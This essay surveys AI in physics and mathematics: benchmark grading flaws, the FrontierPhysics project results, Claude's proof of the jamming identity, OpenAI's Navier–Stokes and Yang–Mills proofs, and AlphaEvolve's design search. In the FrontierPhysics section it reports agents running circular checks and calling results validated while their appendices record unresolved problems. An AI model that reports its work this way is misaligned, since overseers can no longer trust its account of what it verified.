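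The count of 12 depends partly on judgement. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed about the cause in 56 cases, which a third reviewer settled. In 22 of those cases, one of the two had blamed the model. Adding all 22 to the 12 would still attribute only about 14% of the rejections to the model. The reviewers didn't check the 252 accepted answers, so they couldn't find wrong answers that had received credit.

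Faults like these distorted opinion about what AI could do in physics. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, which Epoch AI describes as the first benchmark of complex, research-level physics problems. Ansari and colleagues measured 87.5% on the 54 problems they kept after checking and repair. They measured nearly 83% even before repairing any questions, so most of the difference came from the grading.

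### Whole projects instead of set problems

A month after the near-perfect scores, *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower ones. The study tested 22 models in 26 configurations on 56 research projects. Each configuration attempted every project three times, for a total of 168 attempts. The best, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's coding agent, passed 46 attempts, or 27%. GPT-6 Astra passed 39.

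Forty-two physicists based the tasks on their own research projects, which took about 270 days on average. An agent receives a brief like the one a research leader might give a new team member. It has ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work, and submit numerical results and a paper.

One task concerns a long row of strontium atoms under a laser. At a certain laser setting, the row switches from a disordered state to one in which excited and unexcited atoms alternate. The agent must predict this critical setting, but its simulated apparatus holds at most three atoms. It must calibrate the apparatus, use its measurements to model the atoms' interactions, simulate rows of up to about 30 atoms, and extrapolate to much longer ones. It must also learn from the literature how the ends of a short row distort the result. Astra failed in all three of its reviewed attempts. It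 skipped the calibration and took more measurements than a real laboratory could.

An agent passes only if all its numerical results pass the tests and its work meets every essential requirement set by the task's author, such as using the right class of model. Another AI agent checks these requirements by reading the paper, code and record of the work. Requiring all of them lowers scores quickly, since an agent that met each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. TheoPhysEval, by contrast, required only a correct final answer.

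The results for Opus show roughly how much the grading matters:

| Claude Opus 5.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Set problems, with web search | 92% |
| Whole projects, numerical tests only | 46% |
| Whole projects, numerical tests and essential requirements | 27% |

The requirements about method and writing explain the drop from 46% to 27%. The larger drop, from 92% to 46%, must come from the tasks and their numerical tests. The projects are longer, and the agent has to choose the method. Many involve instruments, noisy data or manufacturing instead of pure theory. Some tests also run the agent's program on hidden cases, so a program that works on the supplied example can still fail.

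Bad grading explains little of the gap. The task authors and a team of physicists read all 168 attempts from one run of Astra, of which 25 had passed, and found nine that were wrongly marked as failures. Correcting these raises its pass rate from 15% to 20%. Wrong rejections were about 6% of the failures, compared with 95% in the Yale-led study. The comparison slightly favors FrontierPhysics, because its reviewers had written some of the tasks they were checking. The choice of AI judge also matters somewhat. When Opus 5.5 and the usual judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the same set of Opus 5.5's attempts, Opus 5.5 passed 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37.

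The reviewers also labelled the causes of the 143 failures, often giving one attempt several labels. They found a lack of rigorous thinking in 48%, poor physical intuition in 34%, problems with the literature in 27% and misread or ignored instructions in 26%. Plain mistakes in physics were less common.

The agents' checks were often circular, because they tested a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, the agents kept an incorrect rule for a sign and adjusted other parameters to compensate. They then described the result as validated, although their appendices recorded the unresolved problem. In another task, the agents wrote programs to measure a faint regular pattern in the distribution of galaxies, which cosmologists use as a ruler. The programs returned a precise length even for data without the pattern,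 so a cosmologist who ran one on real data wouldn't know whether it had measured anything.

The failures of intuition often concerned what matters in practice. When the agents had to choose settings for soldering circuit boards, their risk scores barely changed under clearly dangerous conditions. In a task on ion traps, they calculated the electric fields correctly but didn't connect the depth of the trap to the loss of ions in an experiment. The people who labelled these failures already knew the answers, so some of what they call intuition may be hindsight, or information missing from the brief. The reviewers noted that one assumption in the brief for the strontium task was unclear.

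Ansari and colleagues saw a milder form of the same carelessness in set problems. One question asked for the sum of three numbers. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead. Unlike a set problem, a research project has no answer key to reveal such a slip, so the agent or a supervisor has to catch it.

### Why there had been no breakthrough

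By October 2026, AI agents had solved famous open problems in mathematics, but Chandra and colleagues knew of no comparable breakthrough by an autonomous agent in theoretical physics. Their explanation is that calculation comes late in a physics project. Physicists first have to construct a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into calculations. All 50 problems start after that work is done.

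Chandra and colleagues also describe two weaknesses they have seen in agents. Agents are poor at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is just as interesting, as a good researcher would. Agents also lack research taste, which other researchers have tried to measure. When physicists ask them to propose new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues say that these observations come from experience and conversations, that they can't quantify them, and that others may have had different experiences.

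Ansari and colleagues tested AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of agents that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made much less progress than in mathematics and didn't fully solve any of the problems. This is some direct evidence for the explanation, but the chosen physics problems may simply have been harder or less precisely stated. Kagan-Kans adds that the biggest questions in physics are so open that it is unclear how soon AI can help with them.

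Raju told Kagan-Kans that there will be no second version of the test. The contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could. He could still give agents open research questions, but he doesn't consider that an evaluation.

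## A proof about jammed materials

Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on disordered systems, and Francesco Zamponi are theorists at Sapienza University of Rome. In 2014 they and three colleagues published a theory of how a disordered material turns rigid, and noticed that two numbers in it, *a* and *b*, always added up to 1. Parisi and Zamponi had good reasons to think this relation was true, but for about twelve years they couldn't prove it or find out why it held. *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (Parisi and Zamponi, 2026) gives the reason, which they obtained from Anthropic's Claude in a conversation of 40 prompts.

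### Jamming and its exponents

Sand and foam can flow, but at a high enough density they lock up and behave like solids, even though their grains or bubbles have no regular arrangement. Physicists call this jamming. In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi illustrates this with a box of tennis balls that float without gravity or friction. A few balls bounce around like the molecules of a gas. If more balls are added, or the existing ones are inflated, they eventually hold one another in place. When this happens quickly, the balls can't form a neat stack and freeze in a disordered state.

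Near this point, several properties of the packing follow power laws, in which doubling one quantity always multiplies another by the same factor. A critical exponent is the power in such a law. For example, between neighbouring balls that almost touch but don't press against each other, the density of gaps of size *h* is proportional to *h*^(−α), so very small gaps are common.

| Exponent | What it describes | Value | What the value means |
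|---|---|---|---|
| α | Small gaps between balls | 0.413 | Gaps half as wide are 1.33 times as common |
| θ | Weak forces between touching balls | 0.423 | Forces half as strong are 1.34 times rarer |
| κ | How far balls can still rattle under high pressure | 1.416 | Doubling the pressure divides the average squared movement by 2.67 |

The exponents appear not to depend on the method of preparing the packing or the number of dimensions of space, as Franz, Parisi and colleagues (2017) note in *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems*. Theorists can therefore calculate them in infinitely many dimensions, where the mathematics is easiest. Each sphere there has so many neighbours that their individual effects average out, and the theory becomes exact.

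The 2014 theory builds the three measurable exponents from three others:

α = *a*/*b*, θ = (*c* − *a*)/(*b* − *c*), κ = 1 + *c*,

with *a* = 0.29213, *b* = 0.70787 and *c* = 0.41574. The five physicists proved that *b* = (1 + *c*)/2. They could confirm that *a* + *b* = 1 only by computing both numbers, to as many digits as they liked.

### Why physicists believed it

A sum that stays at 1 however many digits one computes is unlikely to be a coincidence, and a second theory predicted the same thing. Matthieu Wyart, now at EPFL in Lausanne, and his collaborators had started from mechanics. They assumed that a jammed packing is only just stable, and concluded that

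α = 1/(2 + θ) and κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ).

With θ = 0.42311, the formulas give α = 0.41269 and κ = 1.41574, the same values as the 2014 theory. The formulas follow from that theory if *a* + *b* = 1, so proving this identity would explain why the two theories agree.

Simulations also supported the values. According to *The simplest model of jamming* (Franz and Parisi, 2015), the simulated exponents hardly change with dimension once researchers remove the effects of local movements, and they agree with the theory in two dimensions and above. Franz and colleagues later gave an independent argument for the identity in a simpler model, but still wanted a direct proof.

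Physicists used the numbers before they had a proof. As early as August 2015, Zamponi gave a talk in Kyoto entitled *Exact computation of the critical exponents of the jamming transition*. But they still lacked an explanation. In Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* (2026), Zamponi recalls suspecting that the link between the two theories would require "entirely new physical concepts".

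### The missing step

The theory describes the packing near jamming with two curves, *f* and *p*, drawn along the same axis. The curve *f* falls from 1 at the far left to 0 at the far right. The curve *p* comes from a probability and is always positive. The left end of *p* gives the exponent for weak forces, and the right end gives the exponent for small gaps. Nobody has a formula for either curve, but both obey known differential equations, and the equation for *p* contains *a*.

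The proof extracts a fact about *a* without solving either equation.

1. **Multiply and add up.** Take the equation for *p*, multiply it by some other function and integrate over the whole axis. A standard technique, integration by parts, moves the derivatives from *p* to the other function. The result is true for any function that fades fast enough at both ends, but most choices tell you nothing useful.
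2. **Choose *f*(1 − *f*).** This function is a bump that is zero where *f* is 0 or 1 and reaches 1/4 where *f* is 1/2. The equation for *f* contains two awkward terms, and with this choice they cancel two terms from the equation for *p*. What remains is

   *c*(*D* − 2*N*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*K*.

Here *K*, *N* and *D* are the integrals of *p* multiplied by *f*(1 − *f*), by *f*²(1 − *f*) and by the squared slope of *f*.
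3. **Use an old result.** The 2014 paper had already shown that *D* = 2*N*, which means that the theory's solution is on the edge of instability. The left side is therefore zero.
4. **Show that *K* isn't zero.** If *f* stays between 0 and 1, *f*(1 − *f*) is never negative. Since *p* is positive, *K* is positive. The right side can therefore be zero only if *a* + *b* = 1.

The last step is the hardest to make rigorous, because the equation for *f* also has solutions that are negative in places. Computed curves for the physical solution stay between 0 and 1, but they don't prove that it must. Parisi and Zamponi's paper connects *f* to an equation biologists use for the spread of an advantageous gene. The share of a population that carries a gene can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and the same mathematics keeps *f* between 0 and 1.

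### Who did what in the 40 prompts

Asking an AI model was Parisi's idea. Avico (2026) reports in *Due fisici e un'intelligenza artificiale hanno risolto un problema matematico decennale* that the two physicists saw the old problem as an ideal test for the new models. Before asking for a proof, they had Claude study the equations numerically and write a C++ program to solve them, so they could check the conjecture to high precision. By the time they asked why *a* + *b* = 1, Claude had reproduced their results from a decade earlier.

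| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Deriving the equations and the condition *D* = 2*N*, and noticing that *a* + *b* = 1 | Parisi, Zamponi and three colleagues, in 2014 |
| Solving the equations numerically again | Claude |
| Finding the proof | Claude Opus 4.7, with minimal supervision |
| Finding inconsistencies in an early version | Parisi and Zamponi |
| Correcting them | Claude Opus 4.7 |
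| Refining some minor steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model |
| Writing the first draft of the proof | Claude |
| Checking and editing the draft, and cutting obscure or unnecessary parts | Parisi and Zamponi |

In other accounts, the physicists did more of the work. In *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, Lee (2026) quotes a press statement that mentions errors and "several rounds of verification and revision by the authors". Lee adds that the physicists built on Claude's suggestions to reach a more solid proof. The paper says more specifically that Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself". Parisi and Zamponi published the whole conversation, so readers can judge how much Claude contributed. OpenAI did not do this for the gluon formula.

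Parisi and Zamponi say it is hard to explain why they missed the proof. They had never tried this approach. They thought the equations hid a deep, direct relationship between the two curves, and they overlooked a simpler route that was hard to see because so many terms have to cancel. Zamponi told Live Science that a pure mathematician working full time on such equations might well have spotted it. Claude provided mathematical expertise from just outside the two physicists' field.

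Bucci (2026) offers a general explanation of why a language model can do this in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*. A model that has learned from a great deal of mathematics can suggest a standard kind of step, such as a choice of test function, in a setting where nobody has tried it. It doesn't have to measure anything, and people can check the suggestion line by line. The explanation fits this case well because multiplying by a test function is a familiar technique, and the hard part was choosing the right function.

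### What the proof changed

The proof did not change the value of any exponent, and it doesn't determine *c*, which physicists still have to find numerically from the condition *D* = 2*N*. It gives engineers who store grain or pump foam nothing new to use, and the paper makes no new prediction for experimenters to test.

The link between the two theories is more secure. Both describe a packing on the edge of stability, but in the 2014 theory that edge is a property of the mathematical solution, while in Wyart's it is a property of the network of touching spheres. The proof shows that stability in the 2014 theory's sense leads to Wyart's formulas, at least in infinitely many dimensions. It is still unknown whether the 2014 theory can be derived from the mechanics.

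A mathematician would also call the result conditional, because it assumes that the theory's solution exists and takes a particular form close to jamming. Numerical work supports both assumptions, but nobody has proved them for spheres. Mathematicians have done the corresponding work for a well-known model of disordered magnets, and Parisi and Zamponi suggest extending that work.

The proof also explains the physicists' unpublished finding that *a* + *b* still equals 1 for an unphysical version of *p* that changes sign once. The equation in step 2 holds for that version too, so the sum must be 1 unless *K* happens to be zero, which the physicists consider unlikely. The argument may also extend beyond spheres. Franz and colleagues conjectured that the same equations describe a large class of problems in which many continuous variables must satisfy many constraints. Their example was the perceptron,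 a simple model of a neural network, which jams when it has to satisfy too many constraints.

Parisi and Zamponi had hoped that a proof would reveal something new about the equations, and had spent years looking for a hidden symmetry. Perhaps the most useful result for them was learning that the identity doesn't need one.

### Checking an answer to one's own question

Zamponi first read Claude's proof on a plane, after Parisi had sent him the file, and saw at once that the central idea was right. Few people could have recognized this so quickly. He had helped derive the equations, so he didn't have to work out whether Claude had proved the intended statement. He also knew from the 2014 work that *D* − 2*N* is zero, and the rest of the proof follows quickly once the algebra has produced that expression.

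When an AI company proves something no practitioner asked for, someone has to work out what the result means for the field before anyone can use it. Parisi and Zamponi had done that years earlier. They also had to supervise Claude far less than Schwartz did, and a mistake in the algebra would be easier to find. The equation in step 2 should hold even for values of *c* at which *a* + *b* is not 1, so anyone with a program that solves for the two curves can check it by computing both sides.

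People check an argument less strictly when they already believe its conclusion. Parisi and Zamponi did find inconsistencies, and the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* published the paper on 1 July 2026, but the two report no formal proof. If someone finds a gap, physicists will probably still believe that *a* + *b* = 1, for the same reasons as before.

This problem was unusually well prepared for AI. Physics World notes that it had a clear conjecture and a known numerical answer, and lacked only the proof. Zamponi has since used AI on another problem, in which spheres arrive one at a time at random positions and stay there. He told Live Science that AI has greatly sped up writing and optimizing the code, but that he has had to supply the vast majority of the ideas himself.

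## What the Navier–Stokes proof changed for engineers

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations underlie the wing calculation and most other work on the flow of air and water. The proof has changed very little in the work of engineers who use the equations. They weren't waiting for it, whereas Parisi and Zamponi had wanted their proof for twelve years.

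### What the equations say

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**, and ∇ · **u** = 0.

The first Navier–Stokes equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with the parcel's acceleration on the left and the forces on it per unit mass on the right.

| Term | What it describes |
|---|---|
| ∂**u**/∂*t* | How the velocity **u** at a fixed point changes with time |
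| (**u** · ∇)**u** | How a parcel's velocity changes because it moves to a place where the flow is different, as when air speeds up over a wing |
| −∇*p* | The push from high pressure towards low pressure |
| ν∇²**u** | Friction between neighbouring layers, which evens out their speeds; ν is the viscosity |
| **f** | Any external force, such as gravity |
| ∇ · **u** = 0 | As much fluid enters any small region as leaves it |

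One term in the Navier–Stokes equations multiplies the velocity by its own variation in space, so a fast flow can make itself faster. In the extreme case, called finite-time blowup, the speed grows without limit as the flow approaches a definite moment. The same thing happens in a much simpler equation. If a quantity *y* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *y*², then *y* = 1/(1 − *t*), which reaches 10 at *t* = 0.9 and 100 at *t* = 0.99, and has no value at *t* = 1. In a fluid, viscosity opposes this growth, and mathematicians wanted to know whether it always prevents blowup. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody could show whether a flow that starts smooth, with no jumps or kinks, has to stay smooth.

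### A vortex that speeds up as it shrinks

The proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts with a fluid at rest. A smooth force, confined to a limited region and a limited time, sets it moving. Within one unit of time, the speed near one point grows without bound, although the fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded. This can happen at any viscosity.

The fluid near the blowup point forms a vortex. It spirals in towards an axis, circling faster as it moves inwards, and escapes upwards and downwards along the axis. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the radius of the core shrinks in proportion to τ^(1/2) and the speed grows in proportion to τ^(−1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number below 0.01. So when τ falls to a hundredth of its value, the core becomes ten times narrower and the fluid slightly more than ten times faster. The core's volume is then about 1,000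 times smaller and the square of the speed about 100 times larger, so the core has about a tenth of its earlier energy. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy stays finite.

It is easy to invent a flow that blows up and define the force **f** as whatever makes the equation balance, but hard to keep that force smooth up to the moment of blow-up. The vortex alone would need an infinite force in the ring where it joins the calmer fluid outside. OpenAI's system solved this by adding small ripples to the ring. The ripples grow by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid, then die away through friction. While they last, they carry momentum to where the vortex needs it, which cancels the infinite part of the force.

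### How 10,000 agents found the proof

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It decided to test a new model, still in training, on all the open ones. Some groups of agents tried to prove that a smooth flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

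The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof about 88 hours after the project started. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates the computing cost at several million dollars.

The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to combine infinitely many smooth layers of flow into a flow that blows up, but the force they needed wasn't smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to overcome the same obstacle for the Euler equations. They announced their result about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own, and a dispute over credit followed.

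Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to write and check a formal proof in Lean. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) now lists the result among established formal proofs, next to the four-colour theorem. In late November, mathematicians published a shorter argument, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026).

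### Which question the proof settles

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), which can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Two say that a smooth flow with no external force stays smooth forever, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats in every direction (B). The other two say that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown, in infinite space (C) or repeating space (D). OpenAI proved C, and D follows because the flow fits inside a limited region.

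Fefferman's statements A and C could both be true, because A sets the external force to zero and C lets whoever proves it choose the force. The proof of C therefore answers the prize question as Fefferman wrote it, but doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without an external force.

OpenAI solved the version of the problem with an external force, the loophole that Howlett describes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Most specialists had been working on the case without a force, and Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved". Córdoba defended the version with a force, arguing that every known fluid is under some external force. But the most familiar one, uniform gravity, only adds to the pressure in a fluid of constant density and leaves the possible motions unchanged, while OpenAI's force has an intricate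 pattern in space and time.

Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that this kind of vortex requires such a pattern. They considered analytic forces, whose values in any small region determine their values everywhere else. Zero force and uniform gravity are both analytic. With an analytic force, the flow at each moment before the blowup is analytic too. OpenAI's vortex is perfectly symmetrical about its axis in the core, so an analytic flow would also have to be symmetrical in the surrounding ring and couldn't have the ripples. The three mathematicians then showed that a symmetrical flow with these growth rates doesn't blow up.

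Howlett's conclusion that OpenAI's method can never answer the question without a force is slightly stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem excludes unforced flows that have both the symmetrical core and the growth rates of OpenAI's vortex, so an unforced blowup of a different shape is still possible.

Later work also makes it less clear that the force is contrived. *A Simplified Proof* shows that the force can be arbitrarily weak, though not zero, if the fluid starts out moving in the right way. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) found that a tiny change to any smooth force can produce a blowup, but only if "tiny" is measured in a way that gives little weight to fine detail. They insert a miniature copy of OpenAI's vortex into the flow. A copy 100 times smaller needs a force a million times stronger at its peak, but the force acts in a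 millionth of the volume and for a ten-thousandth of the time, so by one such measure the change is ten times smaller. Engineers are very unlikely to encounter such a force by chance.

### Why engineers could work without the answer

Quanta Magazine sees no immediate practical consequences of the proof, because real fluids consist of molecules. Suppose OpenAI's vortex formed in air, with a core 1 centimetre in radius and a speed of 1 metre per second. By the time the core had shrunk to a tenth of a millimetre, the air would be moving at about 100 metres per second. Engineers stop treating air as incompressible at roughly that speed, so the incompressible equations would already give wrong answers. If the core could keep shrinking, it would eventually be smaller than the distance a molecule travels between collisions, and the air could no longer be treated as a continuous fluid.

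The proof shows a breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, which only approximate the laws of physics, and engineers already knew that the approximation has limits. Florian Schaefer of New York University explains in Kovac's *What does OpenAI's blockbuster mathematics proof mean for the real world?* that the equations have a "regime of validity" in which they describe a fluid well enough. Engineers learned where that regime lies by comparing predictions with measurements. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* overstates the result when it reports that the proof implies, at least theoretically, that the laws of physics would break down.

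Engineers also seldom solve the exact equations. The approximate equations in the wing simulations gave good results at ten degrees and unreliable ones near the stall. Neither outcome depended on whether the exact equations can blow up. A proof of statement A would have helped just as little, since a designer can't predict when the wing will stall from knowing that the flow always stays smooth.

Justin Beroz, who runs ReynKo, an engineering company that specializes in turbulence, told Kovac that the proof changes "not much" for engineers. He would like better simulations instead. A new airliner can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and Beroz says that roughly half of the time and cost goes into building and testing physical prototypes because the software is so poor. He gives no breakdown and has a commercial reason to stress the weakness of existing software, so the figure is best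 read as an informed estimate.

Even by his figures, perfect simulation could make an aircraft programme at most twice as fast, and regulators would still want flight tests. The programme spent no time on the blowup question, so answering it does not make the programme any shorter.

### How the methods might help later

Spencer Bryngelson of Georgia Tech expects that a proof like this could have many useful knock-on effects, though it is unclear how. Beroz thinks they might eventually improve simulations. Schaefer hopes that an example where the equations and the physics disagree will help researchers understand where the equations are incomplete. None of them names a program or design that the proof has already improved.

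Programmers often test a flow simulator by inventing a flow, calculating the force it would need, and checking that the simulator reproduces the flow from that force. OpenAI's system constructed the force in its proof the same way, so the vortex in the proof could in principle serve as a very severe test, but simpler invented flows expose most mistakes and are far easier to program.

The ripples affect the vortex through the average momentum they carry, which is also what an engineer's turbulence model has to estimate for small eddies. But the system could choose ripples that gave the result it needed, whereas an engineer has to predict the eddies that a real wing will produce. The proof gives no formula for those eddies, and finding one is the harder problem for aircraft design.

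### A theory that physicists already trusted

Physicists reacted similarly to OpenAI's next result on a prize problem. In late October 2026 the company announced that it had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, and versions of it describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Quantum chromodynamics, the subject of Schwartz's calculation, is one of these versions.

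Physicists can calculate with the theory by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, much as engineers do for airflow. Mathematicians wanted proof that the results approach a definite, consistent theory as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. According to *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), OpenAI's proof establishes this for the pure theory, which contains gluons but no quarks, and builds partly on work by the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban.

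OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five theorists led by David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory. A computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, so the committee concentrated on "whether the theorem proved is the one announced" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit earlier work. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it.

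The prize problem also asks for a proof of the mass gap, and nobody has one. Gluons have no mass, but the theory predicts that they bind into particles that do, and the lightest of these must have a mass above zero. Mathematicians also lack a full proof of confinement, the reason quarks never appear alone. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that some critics argue the official problem demands a stronger form of existence than OpenAI proved, so calling OpenAI's proof half of the prize problem may be too generous.

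Most physicists were unmoved, because particle accelerators had confirmed the predictions of Yang–Mills theory decades earlier. In *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), von Hippel explains that physicists apply the theory using well-tested approximations and simulations. He can imagine needing a rigorous proof only in an unusual case so controversial that sceptics would reject those methods.

### When a proof is the bottleneck

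A missing mathematical result holds up an applied field when people's next decision depends on it and they have no easier way to learn what they need. The Navier–Stokes question met neither condition. Engineers would have built the same wings whatever the answer, and they learned more about those wings from wind tunnels than they could have from either answer. OpenAI had chosen the problem to test its model, and mathematicians had made it famous for reasons unrelated to aircraft.

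Proofs matter more where tests can't cover the dangerous cases. Aircraft control software can face more combinations of inputs than anyone could test, so a proof that it never issues a certain command can replace testing them all. Better calculations matter when calculation limits the accuracy of a measurement, as it can when physicists determine the strength of the strong force from collider data.

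Aerodynamics also has a mathematical bottleneck. Designers need to predict turbulent flow near the stall accurately, on a computer they can afford, with a reliable estimate of the error. A method that was right 95% of the time and flagged the other 5% would be worth far more to Beroz's customers than a proof about whether a fluid's speed can become infinite. AI has changed engineering practice sooner in design problems where a program can score each candidate and the score predicts well how the real object will perform.

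## Automated search for engineering designs

An engineer who can score designs by computer can try thousands of them. Testing 1,000 designs in a laboratory, at one a week, would take 19 years. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, automates the search when a program can do the scoring. Each candidate is a computer program. It may be the finished product, such as a rule for scheduling jobs, or it may describe or search for something else, such as a circuit. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the system, places tasks that need manual experiments outside the system's scope.

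### How the search works

1. **Write a starting program.** An engineer supplies a program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The program can be crude, as long as it runs.
2. **Write an evaluator.** An evaluator is a program that scores candidates automatically. The engineer decides what it measures, and AlphaEvolve can't edit it.
3. **Propose a change.** AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with other programs and their scores. The model replies with specific edits.
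4. **Score the result.** The evaluator runs the edited program. It can begin with easy tests and drop candidates that fail them, which saves computing time.
5. **Repeat.** The new program goes into the database with its score, and the best programs become starting points for later edits. The database also keeps some programs that differ from the leaders, because a weaker program may contain a useful idea.

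Suppose a small data centre has two machines. Machine A has 16 processor cores and 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory free, and machine B has 12 cores and 48 GB. Five jobs arrive one at a time. The first needs 4 cores and 16 GB, the next two need 8 cores and 8 GB each, and the last two need 4 cores and 16 GB each. Each candidate in the search is a rule for choosing a machine for each job, and its score is the number of jobs that fit.

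| Candidate rule | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the machine with the most free cores | The first job takes all of A's memory, so A's other 12 cores are useless | 3 |
| Choose the machine with the most free memory | The first two jobs take all of B's cores, so B's other 24 GB are useless | 3 |
| Choose the machine where the job uses cores and memory most evenly | Both machines end up exactly full | 5 |

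A language model that sees the two low scores might propose a rule that considers cores and memory together. The machines and jobs here are invented, but the even-use rule is the one AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free cores and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's priority is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more otherwise. For the first job, machine A has a priority of −5.5 and machine B has −2.7, so the job goes to B.

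The scores and the stored programs contribute a lot to the search. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier successes, it did worse on both mathematical tasks they tried. AlphaEvolve could change hundreds of lines of code, while its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, could change only 10 to 20. It also needed only thousands of proposals, rather than the millions FunSearch needed from a small model, so each evaluation could use much more computation.

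### The 2025 results

| Problem | Baseline | Result | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | The rule Google was using | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulation on recent workloads outside the search, then measurements after deployment |
| Dividing up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models | A rule written by experts | 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1% | Run time on real chips, including for sizes outside the search |
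| An arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | A highly optimized design | Removed unnecessary bits; no figure for the saving | Tests of the circuit's function and review by chip designers |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications | Exact arithmetic |

The scheduling rule recovers capacity that a machine would otherwise waste when it runs out of memory but still has free cores, or the reverse. The change was fairly safe because the rule only ranks machines that Google's scheduling system has already found can run the job. A poor rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that was too small. Google preferred this short formula to a neural network because engineers could read and fix it. By the time Google DeepMind published *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been running for over a year.

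The training result illustrates the bottleneck formula. Making one calculation 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, which suggests this calculation took about 5% of the total. AlphaEvolve reduced the engineering work from months to days according to the paper, but from weeks to days according to the announcement, so the saving in people's time is a rough estimate.

The circuit result made the least difference. Google put the change into an upcoming chip, but the chip would probably have had the saving anyway. The synthesis tools that chip designers use to turn a written description of a circuit into logic gates had independently found the same saving.

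Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices normally takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, the first improvement in 56 years for matrices of complex numbers. This is progress on a famous problem, but it saves only 2% of the multiplications, and the faster Gemini training doesn't use it. AlphaEvolve sped up that training without changing the mathematics, by choosing better sizes for the blocks into which the software divides a large matrix.

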